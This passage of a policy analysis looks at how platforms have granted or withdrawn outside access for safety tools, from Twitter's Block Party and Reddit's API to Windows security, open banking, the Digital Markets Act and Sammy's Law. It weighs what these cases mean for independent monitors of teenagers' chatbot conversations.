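Apple later built the narrower interface that developers had asked for. MacRumors' *Apple Makes Screen Time API Available to Third-Party Developers* (2021) reported the announcement in June 2021, about two years after the dispute. According to WWDC Notes' *Meet the Screen Time API*, a summary of Apple's presentation to developers, outside apps can use the interface to set limits and monitor a child's activity, but their makers can't find out which apps and websites the child uses.

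This is probably the best outcome in the record, and it shows that platforms could give outside tools access safely. It only partly applies to chatbots, because a time limit works without anyone reading the conversation, while a warning about self-harm requires a program to read it.

### Twitter and Block Party

Tracy Chou, a software engineer, routinely received abuse on Twitter. When someone sent her a death threat, she could block the sender, but she had no easy way to block everyone who had liked or retweeted the threat. Block Party, the company she founded, added that function. It also moved suspicious messages into a separate folder, so users could review them later or ask someone else to.

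Block Party, an anti-harassment tool, ran on Twitter's API. TIME reported that Twitter's previous management had given Block Party free access to data, which suited both sides because Twitter got the tool without spending its own engineers' time on it.

On 2 February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that it would end free API access on 9 February. *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Musk's stated aim was to limit abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". Twitter released the new prices in March, and Gizmodo reported that existing users had 30 days to switch. For $100 a month, a customer could retrieve 10,000 tweets, which Nieman Lab calculated was 0.3% of what researchers could previously collect free in one day. Enterprise plans cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month.

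Block Party's free contract had meanwhile expired, and Twitter wanted $42,000 a month. Tracy Chou, Block Party's founder, said there was no way to afford that. She added in an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure (*Tracy Chou, founder of Block Party*) that the $42,000 tier wouldn't even have covered the access her tool needed.

Block Party (2023) told users on 30 May that its Twitter tools would stop the next day. Accounts became read-only, and the service stopped filtering messages and processing block lists. The company suggested muting certain types of account in Twitter's own settings, but admitted that this would not save the muted messages for review. It also wrote that most other safety tools built on Twitter had already shut down. Block Party survived by moving to a browser extension that helps people tighten their privacy settings on several platforms.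 The extension is useful, but it does not stop harassment by large groups.

Musk's explanation makes little sense for Block Party, an anti-harassment company that Twitter had dealt with for years, though a fee might well deter people who run thousands of spam accounts. TIME suggested a financial motive instead. Twitter's revenue had reportedly fallen by more than two thirds since the takeover, and AI companies wanted text to train their models on. Chou thought that Twitter had set its prices with those companies in mind, and that safety tools suffered because they also need a lot of data.

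Madhavi Singh, the middleware scholar, is harsher in ProMarket. She calls Twitter's and Reddit's withdrawal of free access arbitrary and argues that platforms use access terms to destroy competitive threats. Her explanation fits some of the affected tools, but not Block Party, since Twitter had no mass-blocking product to protect. A better explanation for Block Party is that Twitter didn't consider safety tools when it made the decision. That is still a worry for small companies, because good behaviour would not have protected them.

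Price is likely to matter for chatbots too. A vendor that monitors chats for 100,000 families has to request every child's conversations. By charging for each request, a provider could make that business impossible without banning it, so a mandate that didn't regulate the price might achieve very little.

Prices can also keep changing. *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026) reports that by April 2026 X, formerly Twitter, had dropped its flat plans of $200 and $5,000 a month and was charging by use. The new terms suit hobbyists, prototypes and applications with a limited number of users, but commercial services still need an enterprise plan. Somebody could therefore rebuild a small Block Party today, but would face the same pricing problem as the original if it became popular.

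### Reddit and its exemptions

Reddit avoided Twitter's mistake, at least at first. The volunteers who moderate its communities depend on outside programs, and when Reddit decided to charge for its API in April 2023, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that researchers and developers of moderation tools would keep free access (Fortune, 2023). Reddit said it was targeting AI companies, which had been using its conversations as training data without paying.

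In 2023, Reddit began charging outside apps 24 cents per 1,000 requests for its data. Christian Selig, who made Apollo, the most popular independent app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, disputed the estimate. Apollo and another reading app, Reddit Is Fun, announced that they would close at the end of June.

Reddit's exemptions from its API fees were fairly generous. According to TechTarget, access stayed free for moderation bots, the accessibility apps RedReader and Dystopia, and any app that made fewer than 100 requests a minute with a user's authorisation. Huffman said 90% of apps would pay nothing, and a later company figure, reported in Fortune (2023), was 98%.

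But some moderators did their work in Apollo or Reddit Is Fun, two of the apps that closed, which Reddit counted as ordinary reading apps. Reading apps also compete with Reddit's own app. One developer said that Reddit staff, in calls, had cited server costs and the opportunity lost when people didn't use the official app as reasons for the change. An exemption for "safety tools" at an AI provider would raise the same question of which tools count. A general-purpose app with a good filter could easily be excluded.

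The exemption for moderation bots is now ending. On 30 September 2026, Reddit announced that it would close public access to its API in March 2027. According to Rijo (2026), *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*, Reddit stopped taking new requests for access at the end of October, and from 12 January 2027 it will begin to cut off apps whose developers have not registered or responded. Only partners with written agreements will keep their access after March. In August, a Reddit employee had written that the company would continue to support limited public access and that "It honestly won't happen this year." The final closure does fall in 2027, but Reddit announced the end of public access within two months of that statement.

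Bots can keep running if their developers move them to Devvit, Reddit's own platform for outside software, and about 14,000 apps had registered by early October. Reddit is offering some developers money for the work. In a related change, Reddit ended its RSS feeds, which let any program check a page for new posts without logging in. Moderators who used the feeds for alerts got a substitute, but Reddit said "there is no replacement" for people following communities they don't moderate.

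Reddit gave scraping and automated abuse as its reasons. That is plausible, because a feed that anyone can read without an account is also easy for a scraper to copy. Huffman had said that Reddit's broader tightening of access was meant to improve the user experience, strengthen the advertising business and protect against scraping. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) found two of these three aims believable, and attributed the whole effort to pressure to make more money for shareholders.

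Moderation tools can therefore keep running on Reddit, but they have to move. Five months' notice and some funding are much better than the week Twitter gave. Still, a volunteer with years of working code has to rewrite it for a platform where Reddit decides what may run. Reddit also has its own products to promote. The Next Web (2026) reported that in August Reddit launched Rules Hub, which uses large language models to judge whether a post breaks a community's rules, while announcing tighter limits on the public API. That resembles the order of events at Apple, though Reddit is at least giving outside tools somewhere to go. It's too early to know whether it will treat them fairly.

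Devvit also runs outside code on the platform's own servers, as proposed in the middleware debate. An AI provider might find that easier to accept than sending transcripts to outsiders. But the provider would then control both the chatbot and the servers running the software that checks it.

### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle showed how public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, but it didn't filter content or protect individual users. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave it free to newsrooms and researchers. Fact-checkers and election monitors used it to catch false stories early.

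Journalists also used CrowdTangle to publish lists of the posts that got the most engagement on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often topped. Some Facebook executives disliked those lists and argued that they misrepresented what most people saw. The company, by then called Meta, stopped admitting new users to CrowdTangle in 2022. In March 2024 it announced that it would close the tool that August, less than three months before the American presidential election.

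Meta said a newer product, the Meta Content Library, offered more complete data. Critics objected that only approved academic and non-profit researchers could use the Library, which shut out most newsrooms. In April, the European Commission opened an investigation that covered, among other things, the lack of an adequate replacement for CrowdTangle before the European elections, but Meta still closed the tool on schedule.

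The privacy case for closing CrowdTangle was weak because it dealt in public posts and involved no data misuse like Kogan's. The closure more likely shows that a platform may shut out a tool that embarrasses it. An independent monitor that worked across many families' accounts could count how often a chatbot responded badly to a child in distress. The public would benefit from that count but the provider might not, so the provider would have a reason unrelated to security to restrict the monitor.

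### AI providers in 2025 and 2026

AI providers have begun to withdraw access too, though so far the casualties have mostly been coding tools.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a coding assistant, had to its Claude models, with less than a week's notice. Press reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited a shortage of computing capacity. That August, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid using the model to build competing products. It said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Like Reddit in 2023, Anthropic voluntarily allowed some access for safety work when it restricted its interface.

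Many people had been using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to run outside coding programs such as OpenCode, which connected as if they were Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. In April it stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools, so people had to pay separately to use them with Claude. Anthropic argued that its subscriptions were not designed for such heavy use, while critics thought it was steering customers towards its own software. Both views have some merit. A flat price only works if most people use a moderate amount, and the metered API stayed open to everyone.

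None of these tools was a safety tool. But a parent's chatbot monitor would be more like OpenCode than like the compliance products that large employers use, because it would also have to work through an ordinary consumer account. A provider that blocks outside software from these accounts to protect its prices also blocks the monitor, probably without considering that effect.

A withdrawal that affected safety more directly came in May 2025, when Google stopped showing developers the full reasoning of its Gemini models and gave them summaries instead. Developers complained that they could no longer work out why their products failed. Any deployer that scanned the reasoning for early signs of trouble also lost the original text and had to rely on Google's summary.

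There is no well-known case of an AI provider cutting off an independent child-safety tool, but this is little reassurance because the main consumer chatbots never gave such tools access. The vendors that connect to OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance interfaces are in a stronger position than Block Party was, because large employers pay for the accounts and would complain if the monitoring stopped. But like Block Party, these vendors have no right to stay connected if the provider changes its mind.

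## What have access mandates done in other industries?

Regulators have required Microsoft, banks and the owners of phone operating systems to open interfaces to outsiders, including competitors. Windows is the closest precedent for AI safety tools, because outside companies sell security software for it and Microsoft also sells its own. People have credited or blamed these mandates for much that would probably have happened anyway.

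### Security software on Windows

An antivirus program has to monitor every other program on the computer and stop harmful ones before they cause damage. To do this, vendors have traditionally put part of their software in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Ordinary applications run in user mode, where Windows can restart a failed program without rebooting the computer. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, explains that the kernel gives security products visibility, control and speed, but a defective process there can crash the entire computer.

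In a public undertaking to the European Commission, Microsoft (2009) promised that outside security products could use every Windows API that its own security products used. It would publish the documentation unless that created a security risk, in which case it would license the interface to security vendors without royalties and on non-discriminatory terms. Microsoft could end the undertaking after ten years at the earliest, with a year's notice. The clause was a response to feedback from security vendors, according to an October statement by Microsoft (2009). The undertaking was a promise made under regulatory pressure rather than a law, and it set no minimum level of access and didn't mention the kernel.

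On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Falcon, its protection software for businesses, part of which runs in the Windows kernel. One of the update's new detection rules made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the program had supplied only 20, so Falcon read memory it should not have read and Windows crashed. Many machines crashed again at every restart, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had not tried the update on a small group of customers first, and the update hit 8.5 million devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). These were a small share of the world's Windows machines, but the fault did so much harm because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines and hospitals.

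Microsoft blamed the European Commission for a global IT outage in 2024. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company "cannot legally wall off its operating system in the same way Apple does", as quoted in Brussels Signal's *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (2024). Apple began moving outside security software out of the Mac's kernel in 2019, and MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024) concluded that this change kept Macs from failing in the same way.

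The text of the undertaking supports only part of this complaint. Microsoft could not shut CrowdStrike out of the kernel while its own antivirus product, Defender, stayed there. But it could have built safer interfaces outside the kernel and moved everyone to them, Defender included. The Commission likewise replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security design within competition law, and said that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the arrangement. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking at any time from December 2019, though competition law would still have applied.

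The undertaking made one solution harder, because Microsoft had to rebuild its own product along with everyone else's, but it didn't forbid Microsoft to fix the problem. The extra work may help explain why Apple moved first.

Security vendors had put software in the Windows kernel for years before Microsoft's 2009 undertaking. When Microsoft restricted changes to the kernel in the mid-2000s, Symantec and McAfee protested, and Microsoft agreed to provide new interfaces. The undertaking therefore did not create kernel access, though it probably helped keep it open. The 2024 crash resulted from flaws in CrowdStrike's testing and its decision to update everyone at once. Its Falcon software had also crashed some Linux machines earlier that year, and no regulator had ordered anyone to open the Linux kernel.

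Windows also might not have been safer if Microsoft had been the only company with kernel access. A faulty Defender update could then have hit far more than 1% of machines. With several vendors, more companies can make a mistake, but each mistake reaches fewer computers.

Microsoft has since changed both the rules and the technology. Since April 2025, antivirus vendors have had to meet new conditions to keep the right to have their drivers signed, which Windows requires before it will load them (Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025)). Vendors must test how they would respond to an incident and release updates gradually while watching for trouble, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). These conditions address the CrowdStrike failure, and Microsoft was able to impose them without closing the interface.

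The technical change took longer. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that a new security platform was generally available on Windows 11. It lets a security product run in user mode and still be notified of, and block, activity such as a program starting or a file changing, because Windows does the kernel work for it. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike plans to do so in early 2027, when Microsoft's own Defender is due only as a preview, so Microsoft hasn't given itself a head start.

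In the meantime, outside security software can still run in the Windows kernel. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would keep supporting outside kernel drivers, and CrowdStrike describes the new platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection. A repeat of the July 2024 outage is therefore less likely but still possible.

A monitor that reads copies of a teenager's chats could not crash ChatGPT in this way. A filter that has to approve each reply before it appears is closer to Falcon, because a fault could leave every family that uses it with either no working chatbot or an unfiltered one. The vendor would have to decide in advance which failure it preferred.

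The equal-treatment rule carries over better. OpenAI's systems can examine a whole conversation before its reviewers alert a parent, and equal treatment would give the parent's chosen tool access to the same conversation. But the rule wouldn't help families using a chatbot whose provider has no such alert, and a provider could avoid the duty by never building one.

### Open banking

For years, many budgeting apps got the transaction data they needed by asking for the customer's bank password and copying the bank's web pages, a practice known as screen scraping. Like a monitoring keyboard on a child's phone, screen scraping gives the outside company far more access than it needs.

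Open banking lets other companies access a customer's bank account through an interface that the bank runs, instead of with the customer's password. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, requires banks to let licensed companies read an account or start a payment if the customer agrees. Britain's competition authority went further and made the nine largest banks pay for a common technical standard.

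To connect an app, a customer picks their bank from a list, and the app sends them to the bank's login page to log in and approve the request. The bank then gives the app a token, a digital credential that allows access only to what the customer approved, and the app never receives the password. Under the EU rules, the customer generally has to log in again every 180 days to keep the connection open.

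Financial regulators, not banks, decide which companies may request access to customers' accounts. A company that only reads account data has to register and carry insurance, while one that starts payments faces heavier requirements. Neither may use the data for anything except the service the customer requested. A bank can't require a contract before granting access. It can block a company if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, but it has to report the block to the regulator.

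The body that runs Britain's open banking standard counted about 10 million users in July 2024 and about 15 million a year later. The mandate may not explain this growth, since demand for budgeting and payment apps was enough to get even more Americans to connect their accounts without one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that at least 100 million people had authorised outside access to their account data before any rule required American banks to allow it. The European mandates more plausibly changed how access worked, by replacing passwords with tokens and private deals with licences.

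Open banking's effect on fraud is harder to isolate because the same European directive also introduced a second identity check for most online payments. Neither a fall in payment fraud nor a rise in scams since then can be attributed to open banking. Under the directive, if someone makes an unauthorised payment through an outside company, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. A leaked transcript of a child's conversation has no equivalent remedy, because the loss of privacy can't be reversed.

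The sharpest dispute is over fees. European banks must provide basic access for free, and they complain that this gives them little reason to build good interfaces. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also banned fees in a rule it issued in October 2024, and banks sued immediately. By the following summer the bureau, under new leadership, had turned against its own rule, and JPMorgan Chase told the companies that connect apps to banks that it would start charging them. According to an internal JPMorgan memo reported by CNBC, customers had initiated only 13% of the 1.89 billion data requests the bank received in June 2025, and the rest ran in the background.

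A safety monitor would produce the same pattern, since it is meant to check conversations when the parent isn't looking. A provider could therefore make JPMorgan's argument about cost, with some justification. By November 2025 JPMorgan had signed agreements with companies that accounted for more than 95% of the requests. These deals show that paid access can continue without a mandate, at least where the outside companies are large enough to bargain.

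In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it. In the EU, by contrast, negotiators for the Parliament and member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on replacing the directive. The Commission's original proposal for the replacement would require banks to show customers a dashboard of every company with access to their account and let them withdraw permission there.

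The token is the part of open banking that a chatbot provider could copy most easily. A teenager could log in to ChatGPT, approve a named monitor, and give it permission to send alerts about self-harm and nothing else. The licensing would be harder to copy, because banking already had regulators that were used to vetting companies. Open banking also assumes that the person who consents is the person whose data is shared.

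### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law, places special duties on gatekeepers, the very large companies that the European Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give outsiders free access to the hardware and software features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use. Other articles cover personal data and messaging. Large messaging services must connect with rivals that ask, without weakening encryption, and WhatsApp began connecting with two small European services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in late 2025. The law clearly caused this, since WhatsApp had never offered it before.

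The portability article is even closer to what the parent of the 15-year-old wants. It gives users, and third parties they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the data those users generate on a gatekeeper's service. An alert service needs this access, but the duty applies only to services that the Commission has designated.

Gatekeepers may take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to preserve the integrity of the system. The main dispute is now over how much this exception allows. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail how to open iPhone features to other companies' devices, such as headphones and watches. Apple called the rules bad for its products and users. The Commission replied that it was simply implementing the law, as MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025) reported.

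In the Apple decision, the Commission read the exception narrowly. A gatekeeper could not decide which outsiders deserved access, or refuse a company merely out of distrust. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that legislators had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for refusal, leaving only integrity.

Apple is still fighting that decision. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Apple vs. EU Commission* (2026) announced in May that the EU courts had allowed the charity to intervene on the Commission's side. A separate General Court judgment in July did not settle the matter. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court held that Apple could not attack Article 6(7) by challenging its designation as a gatekeeper. Apple has delayed some features in Europe, such as mirroring an iPhone's screen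 on a Mac, and blames the law. The delays followed from the mandate, but Apple and the Commission dispute whether it made them necessary.

In July 2026, the European Commission applied the law to AI by specifying how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features, including waking an assistant by voice, reading what is on the screen and carrying out tasks in other apps. Google must offer these features to rivals for free, with the user's consent, and make them work as well as they do for its own Gemini. Most of the work is due by August 2027, so users can't try any of the results yet.

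For five of the most sensitive features, Google may require rival assistants to pass a certification, which Google or an independent certifier carries out within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer sees this as a retreat from the Apple decision. Google writes the detailed criteria, approves the certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. Some criteria are also vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The objection is fair, since a company could use that phrase to delay a competitor. But an assistant that can read the screen and send messages can do more damage than a pair of headphones, so some check on who gets those powers seems reasonable.

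Under the decision, rival AI services are to get the same live access to an Android phone's screen as Google's own. This might unintentionally help safety tools, because a monitor could use that access to read both sides of a chatbot conversation. The monitor would have to count as an AI service or apply through a separate process, and it would also have access to everything else on the screen. The duty would fall on Google as the owner of Android, so OpenAI would not have to provide any access.

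The Commission's other AI case, about WhatsApp, rests on ordinary antitrust law rather than the Digital Markets Act. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). That access ended under a policy that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had introduced in October 2025. The policy banned general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp's business interface, which left only Meta AI. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back for a fee.

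The European Commission found that Meta's fee for rival AI chatbots to access WhatsApp was, at first sight, equivalent to the ban on them (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore the old free terms within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal and called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). The full decision also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

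This was fast for competition law, but the order still came nearly eight months after the new policy. Block Party was gone from Twitter within four months of the announcement that ended its free access. A small safety vendor might not last until a regulator stepped in.

The Commission's case, in which AI companies were the ones asking for access, would also be hard to apply to a chatbot provider. It depended on Meta's apparent dominance in messaging and on an interface that had previously been open to outsiders. A parent could not complain of losing access that never existed. Vendors connected to OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance interfaces could complain if they lost access, but they would still have to show that the provider was dominant.

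### The design choices that mattered

| | Windows | European open banking | Android AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets outsiders | Microsoft | Financial regulators | Google or a certifier, for five features |
| Equal treatment | Same interfaces as Microsoft's security products | An interface as reliable as the bank's own online service | Same features as Google's AI services |
| Limits on privilege | Few at first; a route outside the kernel since 2026 | Only what the customer approved | User consent, plus certification for sensitive features |
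| Fees | No royalties | None for basic access | None |
| Who may suspend access | Microsoft, by withdrawing signing rights | The bank, which must tell the regulator | Google, temporarily, if it has evidence of serious harm |

Vetting works best when the company doing it has nothing to gain from a refusal. Banks compete with some of the apps that connect to them, and the European rules took away their power to decide which apps get access. Google will be vetting direct rivals to Gemini. An AI provider that sells parental controls would have the same conflict of interest when vetting an outside monitor, so a mandate would need another body to do the vetting, and that body would need funding.

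An equal-treatment rule appeals to regulators because they don't have to design the interface, only compare the access outsiders get with what the company gives itself. A mandate for chatbots would also need to set a minimum level of access, such as the text of both sides of the conversation, because some providers have no alert of their own to compare with.

Limits on privilege are much easier to set at the start than to add later. Microsoft made its promise in 2009 and released an alternative to kernel access almost 17 years later, after a very public failure. By then the vendors had built their products around the kernel, and some still intend to keep them there. An interface that initially gave monitoring companies complete transcripts would probably be just as hard to narrow once they relied on that access.

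All three regimes ban or restrict charges, and the WhatsApp case shows why. The JPMorgan dispute shows the problem with a complete ban, since constant background requests use computing capacity that somebody has to provide. A cap on charges tied to the cost of each request, as Zuckerman and Brickman proposed for social media, would deal with both problems better than a complete ban. A provider could also reduce that cost by notifying the monitor of each new message, so the monitor doesn't have to check every few minutes.

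Providers need some power to suspend access themselves, because a monitoring company that is leaking children's conversations needs to be cut off within minutes, and a regulator can't act that quickly. European banks have this power but must account for each use of it. Google has a looser version that requires a "consistent body of evidence" of harm, and Wolters Kluwer objects that the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. Suspension also carries a risk for families, since a parent who isn't told that the monitor has stopped may take the absence of alerts as good news.

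## What would a mandate require, and would it reach chatbots?

The most developed American proposal for an access mandate is Sammy's Law, which would make large social media platforms open an interface to outside child-safety software. Its sponsors named it after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died after a drug dealer found him on Snapchat and gave him a fatal dose of fentanyl. Members of both parties introduced the House bill, H.R. 2657, in April 2025, and three senators introduced a Senate version, S. 4159, in March 2026. An earlier House bill, *Sammy's Law of 2023*, included the same interface requirement.

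Under both texts, platforms would have to build the interface, and no data would pass through it until a family chose a tool. The platforms would not have to monitor users or hire anyone to do so. Even the office of Rep. Buddy Carter, one of the bill's two lead House sponsors, wrongly announced it as requiring social media companies to monitor for dangerous activity. LaCasse, in *US Energy and Commerce Committee advances KIDS Act to full House vote*, wrote incorrectly that platforms would have to contract with child-safety firms to screen minors' accounts.

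### What the bill would require

Suppose the parent of the 15-year-old wants an independent tool to monitor the teenager's Instagram account. Under the House bill, a parent could delegate permission for any child under 17, and a child of 13 or older could do so without a parent. Because a stranger could pose as a parent, the bill would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to issue guidance on how to verify requests made on a child's behalf.

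The 15-year-old can't withdraw a permission the parent gave. But closing the account ends the tool's access, and nothing in the bill stops the teenager from opening another.

Once connected, the tool can manage the child's interactions, content and settings on the same terms as the child. For example, it could block a stranger or make the profile private. It can also request copies of what the child posts, sends and receives. The platform may limit these requests to one an hour, so the tool could have to wait up to an hour for new messages, even though the bill calls the interface "real-time". The copies cover only material created after the delegation, and each item is available for 30 days, so a parent can't use the tool to search through old conversations.

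The standard here is what the child can do, so if Instagram can hold back a suspicious message before delivery but the child can't, the safety tool can't either. Microsoft's undertaking on Windows instead used the standard of what Microsoft's own security products could do.

The tool may use the account only to protect the child from harm. The bill counts changes to privacy settings, marketing settings and the stated age as protection, presumably so that a tool could correct a false date of birth. The vendor should pass on only what a parent needs to recognise a listed harm, such as suicide or fraud.

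Under the bill, the platform would have to tell the child about the delegation and provide a current summary of the data it transfers, and the vendor would have to explain what it collects. Makers of monitoring keyboards have no such duty, so on this point teenagers would be better off under the bill than they are in the existing market.

Under the House bill, the FTC, rather than the platform, decides which vendors may connect. To register, a vendor must be based in the United States, be free of foreign control, and store the data in the country. It must delete data within 14 days, except for what it has disclosed under the bill's rules. It must also pass a security review, for which the FTC may require an independent auditor. After that, the vendor is audited every year, and the full report goes to the FTC and a summary to the public. The FTC can suspend or expel a vendor, which can then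 appeal.

Platforms would answer to the FTC as well. A violation would count as a breach of the commission's rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and families, vendors and platforms could file complaints about one another.

Neither bill limits what a platform may charge for access, so a platform that disliked monitoring software could charge more than the vendor can afford, as Twitter did with Block Party. The FTC might treat an unaffordable price as a refusal of access, but a small vendor could go out of business before the FTC decided.

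The bills also leave unclear how quickly a platform could cut off a vendor that was leaking children's messages. The House bill ends the platform's duty when one of the vendor's registration promises stops being true, but it doesn't specify who decides that. Under the Senate bill, the duty continues until the FTC deregisters the vendor. The platform could cite its separate duty to keep transferred data secure, but cutting off the vendor on that basis would be legally risky.

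### How the versions differ

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect a tool for a child aged 13 to 16 | The child or a parent | Only the child |
| Deadline for existing platforms | 30 days after the FTC issues its guidance | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Vendor's nationality | US-based and free of foreign control | Not controlled by a "covered nation", such as China or Russia |
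| Location of data | Only in the United States | Anywhere, but no transfers to covered nations or companies they control |
| General deadline for deletion | 14 days | 5 days |
| Outside checks on the vendor | Security review at registration, then annual audits | Annual audits |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | No special rule | The platform must let the tool receive them without reading them itself |

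The rule on who can connect a tool makes the most difference to families. Under the Senate bill, a parent may connect one only for a child under 13. Most large social networks don't admit children that young, so the right would mainly cover accounts that break the networks' age rules. The parent of the 15-year-old would have to persuade the teenager to connect the tool, as would the parents of a 16-year-old like Sammy Chapman.

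The sponsors present the bill differently. In *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Jon Husted, Mark Warner Lead Bill to Protect Children on Social Media* (2026), Senator Katie Britt's office described it as giving parents the right to know about risky interactions. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that a parent, or any child of 13 or older, could turn the monitoring on, but that is true only of the House bill. The age limit appears in both the Senate bill's definition of a vendor and its main duty, so it is probably deliberate. A reasonable argument for it is that a 16-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a ten-year-old. But requiring the teenager's agreement makes the tool much weaker for worried parents, and if Congress chooses that version, it should do so openly.

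Other parts of the Senate text look less deliberate. After a family withdraws permission, the vendor has five days to delete the child's data under one clause and 15 under another. The Senate bill also has nothing like the House's guidance on verifying requests.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee amended H.R. 2657 before approving it, so some of the bill's terms may have changed since it was introduced. In September 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 2657 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed no committee report or amendment text.

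### The case for the bill, and its costs

Supporters argue that parents can't protect children from what they can't see, and that platforms keep them from using software that could help. Britt's office said the bill would prevent social media companies from blocking outside safety software. In a March 2026 statement on the committee vote, Rep. Kim Schrier's office cited her experience as a paediatrician who had seen online threats damage children's health. Carter told the committee the bill would be worth it if it spared even one family, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*.

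Sammy's father, Samuel Chapman, goes further and says his son would still be alive if the law had been in place, though nobody can know that. Sammy slipped out to meet the dealer after his parents had gone to bed, so the tool would have had to get the messages in time, recognise a drug deal in them, and reach a parent who might have been asleep. Each step is possible, and an alert when the dealer first made contact might have been enough. But the bill doesn't require vendors to show that their software recognises such messages reliably. Its registration and audit rules cover security, ownership and honesty, not how many dangerous messages a tool misses or how many harmless ones it flags.

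The most useful criticism comes from Gardner and Inserra, Cato Institute commentators who like the idea but object to its execution. They call the approach promising because it gives families tools without relying on broad age verification and would let outside developers compete with platforms on safety.

One of them is cost. Most large platforms already run interfaces for advertisers or developers, but Gardner and Inserra think this would reduce only the cost of setting up the new one. They are right that the company would still have to maintain and protect it for as long as the law lasted, but the expense is probably tolerable for a business with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It might be less tolerable for a service that earns very little from its users but is covered by the bill because it has 100 million of them.

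They also object to the House bill's 30-day deadline, arguing that haste could create security holes. Platforms would have more than 30 days' warning, because they could start work when the bill became law, and the FTC would have up to 180 days to write its guidance. But they wouldn't know the security standards until the guidance appeared, and would then have a month to meet them. The Senate bill's fixed 180 days is more realistic. A service that later grows large enough to be covered would get only 30 days, although it could presumably expect to cross the threshold.

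The objection about barriers to new vendors is harder to answer. Gardner and Inserra list registration, rules on where data may be kept, and independent audits at registration and every year after. A start-up would have to pay for all of this before it knew whether parents wanted its product. Bark, which backs the bill, can presumably afford an auditor more easily than a new company can. The House's ownership rule would also exclude a British or Canadian vendor, however good its security.

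Some of this expense is unavoidable, since a company that receives children's private messages should have to prove that it can protect them. The Senate bill could reduce the expense by dropping the separate security review and the US-storage rule while keeping the annual audit. Matching the checks to each vendor's level of access, as European open banking does, would reduce it further. A vendor that received only alerts wouldn't need the same scrutiny as one that stored whole conversations.

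Gardner and Inserra also worry that the FTC itself could pressure vendors to watch for particular opinions. The right of appeal offers some protection, but any public body that decides which monitors may operate will have some influence over what they monitor.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Sammy's Law had not become law by early December 2026, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. A House subcommittee considered it among 18 online safety bills in December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee Advances 18 Child Online Safety Bills*. The full committee approved it 36 to 16 on 5 March 2026. The Washington Times reported that day that the bill had won a few Democratic votes, unlike the committee's larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which passed on party lines.

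The House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to *Kids safety package wins House approval* (2026), a news report on the site of Rep. Lieu's office. The act doesn't include Sammy's Law, and its text in the Congressional Record (2026) has no section requiring platforms to open an interface to outside tools. Under one clause, the section on safeguards and parental controls doesn't prevent parents from authorising a third party to run those controls, but a platform could refuse to connect that third party without breaking the clause.

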